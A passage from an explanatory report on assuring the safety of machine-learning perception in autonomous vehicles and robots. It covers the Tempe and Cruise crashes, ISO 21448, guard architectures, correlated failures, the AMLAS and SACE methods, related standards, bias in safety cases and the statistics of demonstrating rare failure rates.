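Exponent and Koopman differ on the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided it if the software had triggered braking as the woman landed, but that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman counts the late braking as a failure because the industry so often advertises its vehicles' fast reactions. That is a severe standard, since only an instant response would have prevented the impact. Koopman's criticism of the preceding seconds is stronger. The taxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Its software then failed to treat the other car heading towards her as a warning.

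In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that a taxi with the updated software would have stayed still. The update addresses a scenario that has already happened, but a safety case also has to account for scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

### Hazards without a fault

Investigators found no failed part in either vehicle that could explain the crash. ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, either because the system's specification leaves something out or because the system does not perform well enough. In Tempe, the missing allowance for people crossing mid-block was a gap in the specification, and the changing classifications were poor performance. The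 introduction to ISO 21448 describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

A weakness of this kind causes harm only under a *triggering condition*, such as low sun or a person lying close to the bumper. Engineers using the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. If they know a scenario is hazardous, they can modify the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to someone else, and then test the result. They can do none of this for a hazardous scenario that nobody has identified.

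ISO 21448 therefore has companies limit the total risk from unknown scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A company sets an acceptable level for the remaining risk, explores real roads for new scenarios, tests a fleet over a long period and keeps monitoring the vehicles after release.

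The standard's worked example is an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. Such braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If all vehicles together travel *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the system may brake falsely at most once every *M*/*A* kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is cautious because most false braking does not cause a collision, but generous because it ignores the rear-end collisions that emergency braking fails to prevent.

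With a limit like this, a company must show that unknown scenarios rarely cause harm, but does not have to list them. However, the evidence comes from counting events on the road, so it applies only to one version of the software on the kinds of roads driven. Collecting it can also require an impractical amount of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving and found none that could fully replace it.

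Simulation can turn some unknown scenarios into known ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates layouts for a simulated vehicle and flags any in which the vehicle breaches its safety limits. The layouts combine features such as clutter, narrow passages and objects that block the view. The search can find unexpected combinations, but only of features its designers chose to include. It would not have found Cruise's problem unless they had thought of a person underneath the vehicle.

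For known triggering conditions, engineers can replace a general warning with a measured limit. *When and How Severely* (2026) does this for models that drive from camera images, using sensor noise as the triggering condition. A single noise limit for all six scenarios tested was needlessly strict for four of them, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each. It also measures the severity of the resulting errors, because two conditions with the same average error can differ in how often they cause a serious one. To use these limits on the road, a car would have to measure the noise and correctly recognise which scenario it was in.

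After release, companies can look for early signs of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest monitoring lesser claims in the safety case, for example that a car stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty, while frequent breaches across the fleet suggest that the safety case itself is wrong.

Monitoring also depends on people passing on what they learn. The full video of the San Francisco crash was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's employees got no notification until 6:28. For at least a week, the company did not interview the remote operators, who had watched the taxi pull over. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

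### What eight architectures let engineers claim

ISO 21448 sets out what a company must show about perception, but the company must also decide how much of its safety case should depend on perception. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of arranging learned components and guards. In the table, an *action guard* is conventional software that checks commands against a local model built by learned perception. A *backup guard* is a cruder device with its own sensing and no AI.

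| | Arrangement | What engineers can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and learned actions, with no guard | Nothing with confidence |
| 2 | Learned components with a backup guard | A strong claim about the hazards that the backup guard can detect and handle |
| 3 | Learned components with an action guard that uses the same local model | Commands are safe if the local model is right |
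| 4 | Learned components with an action guard and a backup guard | The same strong claim, with fewer interventions by the backup guard |
| 5 | An action guard with its own learned perception and local model | No assured claim, unless something compares the two local models |
| 6 | An action guard and two different perception systems that build one local model | A weak claim about the whole system |
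| 7 | The sixth arrangement with a backup guard | A strong claim, and a weak one that the backup guard will rarely intervene |
| 8 | The seventh arrangement with several backup guards and a detector that selects one | A strong claim, with interventions better suited to the conditions |

Bloomfield and Rushby associate a weak claim with failure rates of around 1 in 1,000 and a strong one with around 1 in a billion, though they call these figures speculative. Every strong claim in the table depends on a backup guard that does not use AI. The other components mainly determine how pleasant and useful the system is.

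For example, a self-driving car's main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A backup guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. An additional safety system with learned perception might also fail to identify the object, but detect it early enough to change lanes. Suppose the main system creates a dangerous situation every 100 hours and the safety system resolves nine out of ten. The backup guard then has to brake once every 1,000 hours. If the safety system is much worse than that, passengers will experience hard braking more often, but the strong claim still holds as long as the backup guard works.

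However, the backup guard faces only the situations that the other components handled badly, and these may be unusually difficult for it too. A radar that detects 99.99 per cent of obstacles might do much worse with the few that both learned systems missed. Engineers therefore need evidence of how the backup guard performs in such cases, not just on average.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that giving an action guard separate perception should improve safety, and Volvo's separate system did well in simulation. They still give the design a low rating because, they argue, engineers cannot show how much it improves safety. Two local models also create a practical problem when they disagree. If the car brakes for any object that appears in either one, it will have the false alarms of both.

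Merging the two avoids the disagreement but can introduce new errors. Uber's software gave some sensors priority over others but also favoured the most recent detection, so it switched from relying on one sensor to relying on another. This contributed to the changing classifications in Tempe. Companies now use better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to assure them. Another option is for the safety system to do the easier task of detecting objects without identifying them, and to keep a cautious distance from all of them. Cruise's taxi braked in response to a signal of this type when its software could no longer track the woman as a pedestrian.

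### Two channels that make the same mistake

The case for using two perception systems is that one will often detect what the other misses. Suppose each misses a person once in 10,000 encounters. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters.

Now suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is difficult, perhaps because the person is lying on a dark road. Each system misses one in ten of these people and never misses anyone else. Each still misses one person in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same person in 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 of encounters, or once in 100,000. That is a thousand times more often than the independent figure. In general, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two systems' chances of missing a person in a given type of encounter, with averages *p*₁ and *p*₂. Then

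probability that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive when the same encounters tend to be difficult for both systems. Two camera networks with different training data may both do badly in the dark. A camera and a radar are a better pair because darkness does not affect the radar, but a raised leg beside a bumper could be hard for both.

Ordinary software has the same problem. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million test cases on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs were easier to get wrong.

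A company can measure joint errors by running both perception systems on the same labelled recordings. In a million encounters, the independent systems in the example would have a 1 per cent chance of producing any joint misses, while the systems that share difficult encounters would produce about ten. Even one joint miss would therefore be a strong sign of a shared weakness. But a test with no joint misses would not come close to establishing independence, because it would still be consistent with up to about three joint misses per million encounters, which is 300 times the rate that independence predicts.

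Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that engineers can gain modest confidence that perception systems fail independently, but cannot validate it. They add that engineers seem to keep finding new difficult cases however many they collect, and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They accept that combined systems are generally more reliable than individual ones. A company can therefore reasonably use two systems, but should not multiply their failure rates in its safety case.

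### A guard for each set of conditions

Engineers can narrow the conditions in which a guard has to work, instead of assuring perception everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, call these narrow operating domains *micro-ODDs*, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". In traffic, a forward-facing radar that triggers the brakes may be enough. On an open highway, a guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed gradually. Each guard would cause fewer false alarms than one that had to work everywhere.

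Not every micro-ODD has a suitable guard yet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. A company without a guard for intersections would have to keep its cars away from them or make a weaker claim.

The car also needs a detector to recognise its conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby write in their workshop paper that this detector will probably need machine learning, but in their longer report they raise the possibility that it could work without AI. The difference matters because a mistake by the detector could switch off the one guard the car needs. They argue that recognising a highway is much easier than recognising everything on it, which seems right, although roadworks and slip roads would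 make the highway harder to recognise. The warehouse company's task is easier because its robots can use their position on a map, instead of images, to select the guard for the fast aisles or the packing area.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Even on a familiar road, a car may also encounter something unlike anything in its perception network's training data. An *out-of-distribution detector* estimates whether an input resembles that data, so that the car can slow down if it does not. Researchers often set such a detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measure its miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. On image-classification benchmarks in the early 2020s, miss rates often exceeded 50 per cent when the unfamiliar images looked similar to the training classes. Detectors did better with images that looked very different, but those are also the easiest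 for a person to anticipate.

The 5 per cent of familiar inputs that the detector rejects would also be a problem. If the warehouse robot checks its cameras 20 times a second, it would average one false alarm a second, or 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. To reduce these to six per shift, the company would have to make false alarms 4,800 times rarer, and the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs. The robot could wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, but at 2 metres per second it would travel a metre during a half-second wait.

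A familiar input can also lead to an error. A person pushing a bicycle is a fairly ordinary sight, and Cruise's software had correctly tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before it lost her. In both crashes, the perception output contained a warning. Uber's software changed its classification of one object several times within about a second, and Cruise's lost a pedestrian who had been a few metres away. A monitor could check for such inconsistencies without any information about the training data.

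Bloomfield and Rushby propose building perception around *predictive processing*, which many researchers believe is how human perception works. Most systems interpret each new set of sensor data and then update the local model. A predictive system instead uses its local model to predict what the sensors will detect next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error counts as a surprise and prompts a slower, more thorough analysis. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, for example, the system may infer that a white truck, hard to see against a bright sky, is blocking the view, and slow down before any sensor has identified the truck.

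Such a system might have kept the injured woman in Cruise's local model after the sensors lost her, since people do not vanish. But it would still depend on learned components, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to support only modest confidence. They would use it to make emergencies less frequent and rely on a conventional backup guard to handle the rest.

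## Passing safety requirements from the system to the AI component

Even with a conventional backup guard, a company has to decide how good its learned perception must be. Its engineers might accept that the guard will have to brake for a missed pedestrian once in every 1,000 encounters. They then have to turn that figure into a requirement for the team training the perception network, and later show that the network meets it. In a safety case, they do this by breaking a claim about the whole system into smaller claims about its components.

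### Claims, subclaims and evidence

The warehouse robot needs 1.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. Part of its safety argument might look like this:

- Claim: the robot stops before it reaches anyone standing in its path.
  - Subclaim: perception reports the correct distance to everyone within 3 metres ahead. Evidence: tests on labelled recordings.
  - Subclaim: the guard orders full braking before that distance falls below the stopping distance. Evidence: a proof and a code review.
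  - Subclaim: the brakes respond within a quarter of a second and slow the loaded robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. Evidence: brake trials.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York, each claim is a "goal", the reason for splitting it is a "strategy", and each piece of evidence is a "solution". Boxes at the side hold the context, assumptions and justifications. The main alternative, claims-arguments-evidence, has fewer symbols and emphasizes the reasoning that links one level to the next.

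Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, allow only five kinds of step in this second notation. An engineer can split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim, make it more precise, calculate it from other values, or support it directly with evidence. Each step also needs a *side claim* that explains why the lower level is enough to establish the upper one. For the robot, the side claim must state that the floor is level, because on a steep ramp all three subclaims could be true and the robot could still hit someone.

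John Rushby suggests, on his website at SRI, judging the two parts of such a tree by different standards. The evidence at the bottom concerns the real world, so it should be judged by how strongly it supports the claim above it. Everything higher up is reasoning, so the subclaims there should entail the claim above them. The subclaims about the guard and the brakes can meet both standards, because engineers can specify exactly what a guard or a brake must do. The subclaim about perception is much harder to specify, although it looks just as precise.

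### Why "detect pedestrians" resists specification

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish requirements, which describe the effects a system should have on its surroundings, from specifications, which describe how the system will achieve them. They say engineers must then verify that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the finished component satisfies the specification, and that anything in the component that nobody asked for, such as an unused function in a software library, is harmless.

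This process has an excellent record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. Software-related accidents came from flawed requirements, as with MCAS. Learned components are difficult both to specify and to verify. A company that puts a neural network in its robot still has to find the right requirements, but it loses its most dependable way of showing that a component meets them.

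Developers use a neural network to detect pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrays of numbers from a camera show one. They collect images, have people label the pedestrians in them, and train the network to reproduce the labels, which then serve as the specification. Somebody has to decide whether a person in a wheelchair, a pair of feet under a parked van or a woman pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and a labeller may decide in a few seconds without knowing that the decision affects safety.

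Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap". They acknowledge that machine learning is attractive partly because requirements can be left implicit in the data. Leaving them implicit works badly for rare events such as accidents, because the data contain very little about them. Engineers also cannot show that everything else the network has learned is harmless, because they cannot inspect its weights as they would a software library.

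### From a pedestrian crossing to a box of pixels

Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at York to make the translation from system to network explicit. It has six stages, each of which ends with a section of the safety case. Engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with the details of their own component. The guidance follows a car's pedestrian detector through many of the steps, and its requirement changes as follows:

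| What the requirement is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The component's job in the car | At 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| The network's output | Draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit |
| Performance | Locate the relevant feature within 5 pixels, and identify anyone in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
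| Robustness | Do this in all the expected lighting, whatever the person's pose |

In the scoping stage, engineers derive the requirement in the top row from the hazards of the whole car. It would be the same if a conventional program did the detecting. They can make it less strict if another component, such as a radar without machine learning, would catch some of the misses. In the second stage, they write the requirements in the other rows and use expert reviews or simulation to check that a network meeting them would make the car safe enough.

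That check is essential, because a small change in wording can have a large effect. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away then appear 30 pixels below the horizon. A sideways error of 5 pixels shifts the pedestrian's estimated position by a quarter of a metre. But if the car judges distance by where the feet are, an upward error of 5 pixels makes the pedestrian seem to be 60 metres away, so a network could meet the 5-pixel requirement and still give the guard a distance 10 metres too long.

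The accuracy figure is also ambiguous. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct, so if only 5 per cent of the test images contain a person, a network that never reports anyone is 95 per cent accurate and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for this kind of reason, and recommend setting limits on both misses and false detections.

In the third stage, engineers write data requirements for how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the images must be. For example, the camera positions must resemble those on the car, the images must cover every time of day, and labellers must record each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road. Completeness soon becomes impractical. In an example with road signs, 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations,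 without counting dirt, damage and glare. Some images are also too dangerous to collect, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Engineers must either justify each gap or fill it with simulated images and show that the simulation is realistic enough.

In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate networks, test them and record why they chose one. A programmer can usually trace a failed test in a conventional program to a faulty line, but developers testing a network may find only that most failures occur in bright sunlight. The obvious remedy is then to collect more images taken in bright sunlight and train the network again.

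In the fifth stage, a separate team verifies the chosen network using images that the developers have never seen, because developers who knew the test images could fix each failure individually without fixing the general weakness behind it. The testers try to make the network fail, so they concentrate on difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden person. They may also use mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof about tiny changes in pixel values is little evidence of whether the network will work in rain.

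The final stage is deployment, when engineers design the rest of the car to tolerate the errors they now expect. The car may monitor the light level and return control to the driver at dusk if the network has only been assured for daylight. It may also keep a record of a pedestrian who disappears behind an obstacle. Hawkins and colleagues limit this record to a small number of images, so it would help if the software briefly failed to detect the pedestrian, but not if it never detected them again.

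### Misses per image and misses per pedestrian

A car records each pedestrian in many images, so a network that misses a person in one image can still detect them in the next. Engineers can therefore set a less demanding requirement for single images. Suppose a network misses a given pedestrian in 10 per cent of images, and the car responds if the network detects the person in at least one of five. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the same cause, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, produces every miss, the network fails in all five images or in none, and the chance of missing the person is still 10 per cent.

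The true figure can be close to the worst case even when only some of the misses have a lasting cause. Suppose the network always misses one pedestrian in 20 and misses the others at random in about 5 per cent of images. Its overall miss rate per image is again 10 per cent. Over five images, the network will almost never miss any of the other pedestrians every time, but the car still fails to detect one pedestrian in 20, which is 5,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

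Independence is a poor assumption for consecutive images. At 20 images a second, a camera takes five images in a fifth of a second. A car at 12 metres per second moves 2.4 metres in that time, so the pedestrian, the coat and the wall look almost the same in each image.

The car's rule for combining images also matters. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which the network is right in 80 per cent of images and the car follows the majority result. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time, but they do not mention independence in the example. A majority rule misses more people than a rule that responds to any detection, but raises fewer false alarms. The table compares the two rules for a network that misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images and detects a non-existent one in 1 per cent, assuming independent errors.

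| The car responds if it detects a person in | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one image of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| At least three images of five | 1 in 117 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the errors are identical in all five images, both rules miss one person in ten and raise a false alarm one time in 100. A requirement for single images is therefore of little use until engineers have chosen a rule and measured how errors persist from one image to the next.

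Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar translation for stop signs. They divide the number of signs that a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles by the number of signs along the way, which gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule to convert that chance into a requirement for detecting signs in images. In their example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of images, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

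At 12 metres per second, a camera taking 20 images a second would photograph the sign about 130 times over those 80 metres. A network that missed each sign in seven of these images would be adequate, with an average detection rate of about 95 per cent. A network that detected 19 signs out of 20 in every image and never detected the twentieth would have about the same average, but the car would drive through a junction. The requirement excludes the second network only if engineers apply it to each sign separately instead of averaging over all the images.

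The next step in the example makes averaging more likely. Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for *mean average precision*, a standard measure that reflects misses, false detections and how well the boxes overlap with the true ones. They say engineers must show that a network with this score also meets the original three requirements. That would be hard, since a network can reach the same score with more misses and fewer false detections. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

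A better test would count missed signs or pedestrians instead of missed images. This needs no assumption about independence, but it leaves much less data, since a million images at 130 images per sign contain fewer than 8,000 signs.

### What the component's safety case takes for granted

An AMLAS safety case assumes that someone else has already found the right safety requirements for the whole system. York's companion guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), now in version 1.1, covers that work for the complete vehicle or robot. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE as the first detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. SACE has eight stages, and engineers using it derive the safety requirements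 by analysing the system in its environment. They then pass some of these requirements down to the learned component, where AMLAS begins. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for trains still at the concept stage, so that a company can judge whether a design is feasible before spending much money on it.

Engineers also have to revisit the system's requirements when the AI component reveals a new hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which such a hazard emerged once clinicians were using it. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the image. A requirement about correct diagnoses did not cover this error, so the team had to return to its original hazard analysis.

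Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough outside trial of AMLAS in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector used in emergency braking, and published it with the software. They chose a minimal operational design domain and the car existed only in a simulator, but the safety case still contained 34 documents and other items of evidence. They concluded that synthetic images are a particularly weak source of examples without pedestrians, presumably because a simulated street contains fewer of the odd objects that a network could mistake for a person. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate networks involves important safety trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.

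The trial shows that a team unconnected with York can follow the method from beginning to end, but not that the resulting system would be safe on a road or that a team with a poor network would have noticed. Paterson and colleagues mention trials elsewhere with similar aims, one on a wildfire alert system and another on a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The hardest part of the sepsis trial was agreeing on which treatments counted as unsafe.

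### Component assurance in standards

Standards bodies have been writing their own versions of this process for cars, aircraft and industrial machinery. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, for cars, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before it has the wider agreement needed for a full international standard. It complements the two car standards on electronic malfunctions and on hazards that arise without a fault. Companies that follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and argue that the evidence is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

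The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Conventional aviation software development goes from requirements down to code and back up through tests, which engineers draw as a V. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and verifying the result, making the diagram a W. EASA published the second edition of its guidance in March 2024 and began consulting on formal rules based on this work in November 2025. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that EASA's earlier guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Applicants therefore worked through a set of objectives and did not have to construct one overall argument.

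SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard for aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The first edition is limited to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, so it covers a runway detector but not a controller trained by trial and error, like the one planned for the Have Leash flight test.

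For industrial equipment, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was also still in draft in 2025. It covers functional safety, which concerns the electronic systems that keep machinery safe. It builds on a technical report of January 2024 that sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, those that need additional measures, and those for which no known set of measures is sufficient. The classes are useful to the warehouse company because a small learned model with three inputs may belong in a different class from a network that interprets camera images.

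These documents give companies a shared sequence of steps and make it harder to miss one, but they do not remove the difficulty with the stop signs. Borg and colleagues write that, with such standards, each organisation still has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough.

### Making AI safe or using AI safely

Some safety engineers think too much of this effort is going into the component. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to build systems that "Use AI Safely" instead of pursuing "Safe AI". They argue that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Engineers lack this knowledge of a neural network, so the paper recommends treating it as an untrusted black box and checking it from outside while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome better training and testing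 but think these provide little credible assurance. Their 2024 paper also objects to relying on adjustments to an AI model for protection against that same model.

The University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) starts from the opposite concern, that nobody can assure a system without first establishing justified confidence in its machine learning. This argument is strongest for perception, because on a city street even the guard may depend on a learned component. Engineers then have to assure that component, and an instruction to use AI safely gives them no method for doing so.

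Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this. They acknowledge the problem in their 2025 paper, and in their longer report they say that both perspectives are necessary and ask how much credit a safety case should take for the quality of its AI components. A safety case for a robot inside a virtual cage does not need to take any, but one for a car with no backup guard would have to take full credit, which they consider unjustifiable.

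Most designs lie between these extremes, and even modest credit can be valuable. Suppose a company wants at most one collision in a billion encounters. If its backup guard fails in one of every million dangerous situations, the company can meet that target even if perception causes such a situation once in every 1,000 encounters. It could plausibly demonstrate that rate for perception with a method like AMLAS. As with any backup guard, the guard's failure rate has to be estimated from the encounters that perception handles badly.

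The two sides also consider different systems. Bloomfield and Rushby aim much of their criticism at attempts to align large language models, which developers often test without knowing where people will use them. Paterson and colleagues do not focus on generative models, and they regard safety as a property of the whole system. For example, a requirement to detect pedestrians 50 metres from a crossing comes from a particular car's braking distance.

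Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why generative models are harder to fit into either approach. Developers discover what such a model can do after training it. A supplier may also update the model without the system owner having any control over the change, which leaves the owner with a safety case for a version that is no longer in the system.

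The warehouse company should follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice and first look for a fence, a speed limiter or a laser scanner that makes the network's errors harmless. If a requirement remains, such as detecting a worker hidden from the scanner, the company should assure the network itself, and York's method is a sensible way to do so. The claim about the network will be much weaker than the claim about the fence, so the safety case should keep them separate.

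### Doubts and confirmation bias

Both approaches end in a document whose writers want to reach a particular conclusion. Critics say this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among four common criticisms of safety cases. The others are that engineers get too little guidance on building good arguments, that the value of a safety case depends on the regulator's culture, and that safety cases express uncertainty poorly.

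Nancy Leveson, who created STPA, has long objected that safety cases encourage bias. She argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and that they would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod's safety case is an example of this bias. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review, wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

Ready-made argument patterns could make the problem worse. The top box in an AMLAS pattern already contains the claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements, and the team fills in the boxes below. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong circumstances can be dangerous. But AMLAS also includes a separate team whose job is to make the network fail, a practical defence that many older safety cases lacked.

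In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, engineers record each reason for doubting a claim as a *defeater*, which becomes part of the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds in their templates. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording of a pedestrian whom the network missed in every image. An *undercutting* defeater removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. For example, discovering that misses persist from one image to the next would undercut a claim of one miss in 100,000, even if nobody had yet recorded a missed pedestrian.

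The team then has to answer each defeater by adding evidence, changing the system or weakening the claim. In the example with five images, it could measure how often the network misses the same person in all five, and might have to raise its estimate from one in 100,000 to one in 20. The defeater and the answer both stay in the safety case, so a later reader can see why the estimate changed. Engineers can also write a *counter-case*, a full argument that the claim is false, which is close to what Leveson recommends. Bloomfield and Rushby say the finished argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion.

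A biased team can still write down weak doubts and answer them convincingly. Bloomfield and colleagues name personal bias as a possible source of doubt about a safety case, but their templates do not include methods for reducing it. They also say that combining doubts numerically is a research topic, so engineers often judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough. That judgement is especially difficult for a learned component, because no obvious test would settle the most important doubt, that the network cannot detect some unknown kind of pedestrian.

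Review by outsiders is probably better protection than any notation. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which British defence staff and experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates. A company could do the same for its warehouse robot with people who have no stake in the launch, such as the workers who will share the aisles with it. Those workers may know that someone regularly kneels behind the packing table to clear a jam, where the cameras would see only the top of a head.

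## How much evidence rare failures require

Workers can add a dangerous situation to a company's list, such as a colleague behind a packing table, but they can't tell the company how often its robots will meet situations that nobody mentioned. To find that out, the company has to run the robots and count failures, and it will see very few if failures are rare enough to be acceptable.

### What testing without failures shows

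Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then e^(−λ*T*). A clean record over *T* hours does not show that λ is zero, but it makes high values of λ implausible, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. To reach a confidence level *C*, engineers reject every rate at which the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for λ gives the upper limit:

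λ < −ln(1 − *C*)/*T*

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/*T*. If the warehouse robot works for 3,000 hours without hitting anyone, its true rate could still be as high as one collision with a person every 1,000 hours.

Aircraft have to meet a far stricter target. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected during the combined operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and derive a target of roughly one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft.

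Driving has a higher accident rate, so the test is shorter but still impractical before launch. In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to US road deaths, which then ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles. It found that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

Matching the safety of human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be a disaster because driverless cars would still kill about 320 people a year in Germany. The table shows what stricter targets would require of 100 test cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour.

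| Target death rate | Miles needed without a death | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The US rate RAND used | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Ten times lower | 2.75 billion | 125 |
| A hundred times lower | 27.5 billion | 1,250 |

A single death during the test would raise the first requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A company that wanted to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of showing that it is below a limit, would need to record about 96 deaths. At the US rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

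These figures also assume that the test resembles real use. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix, for example, are poor evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that making a test realistic enough is demanding even for a target of one failure in 1,000. Engineers have to draw the tests at random from the conditions the system will meet, recognise every failure, and rule out gradual changes such as memory slowly filling up.

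### Confidence that comes before testing

No aircraft maker has ever run a 3-billion-hour test, but airliners' safety record justifies their approval. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that certification relies mainly on examining the design, from its requirements down to its code. This gives engineers reason to think the software has no faults that matter, and a modest amount of testing then supports a much stronger claim about safety than it would alone.

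If nothing else is known about a system's reliability, *n* hours of testing without a failure give only an even chance that the next *n* hours will also be free of failures. The chance of getting through the next 10*n* hours without a failure is one in 11.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to include the examination of the design in the calculation. Let *p* be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no relevant faults and will therefore never fail. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another *m* hours is

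[*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ(*T* + *m*))] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ*T*)]

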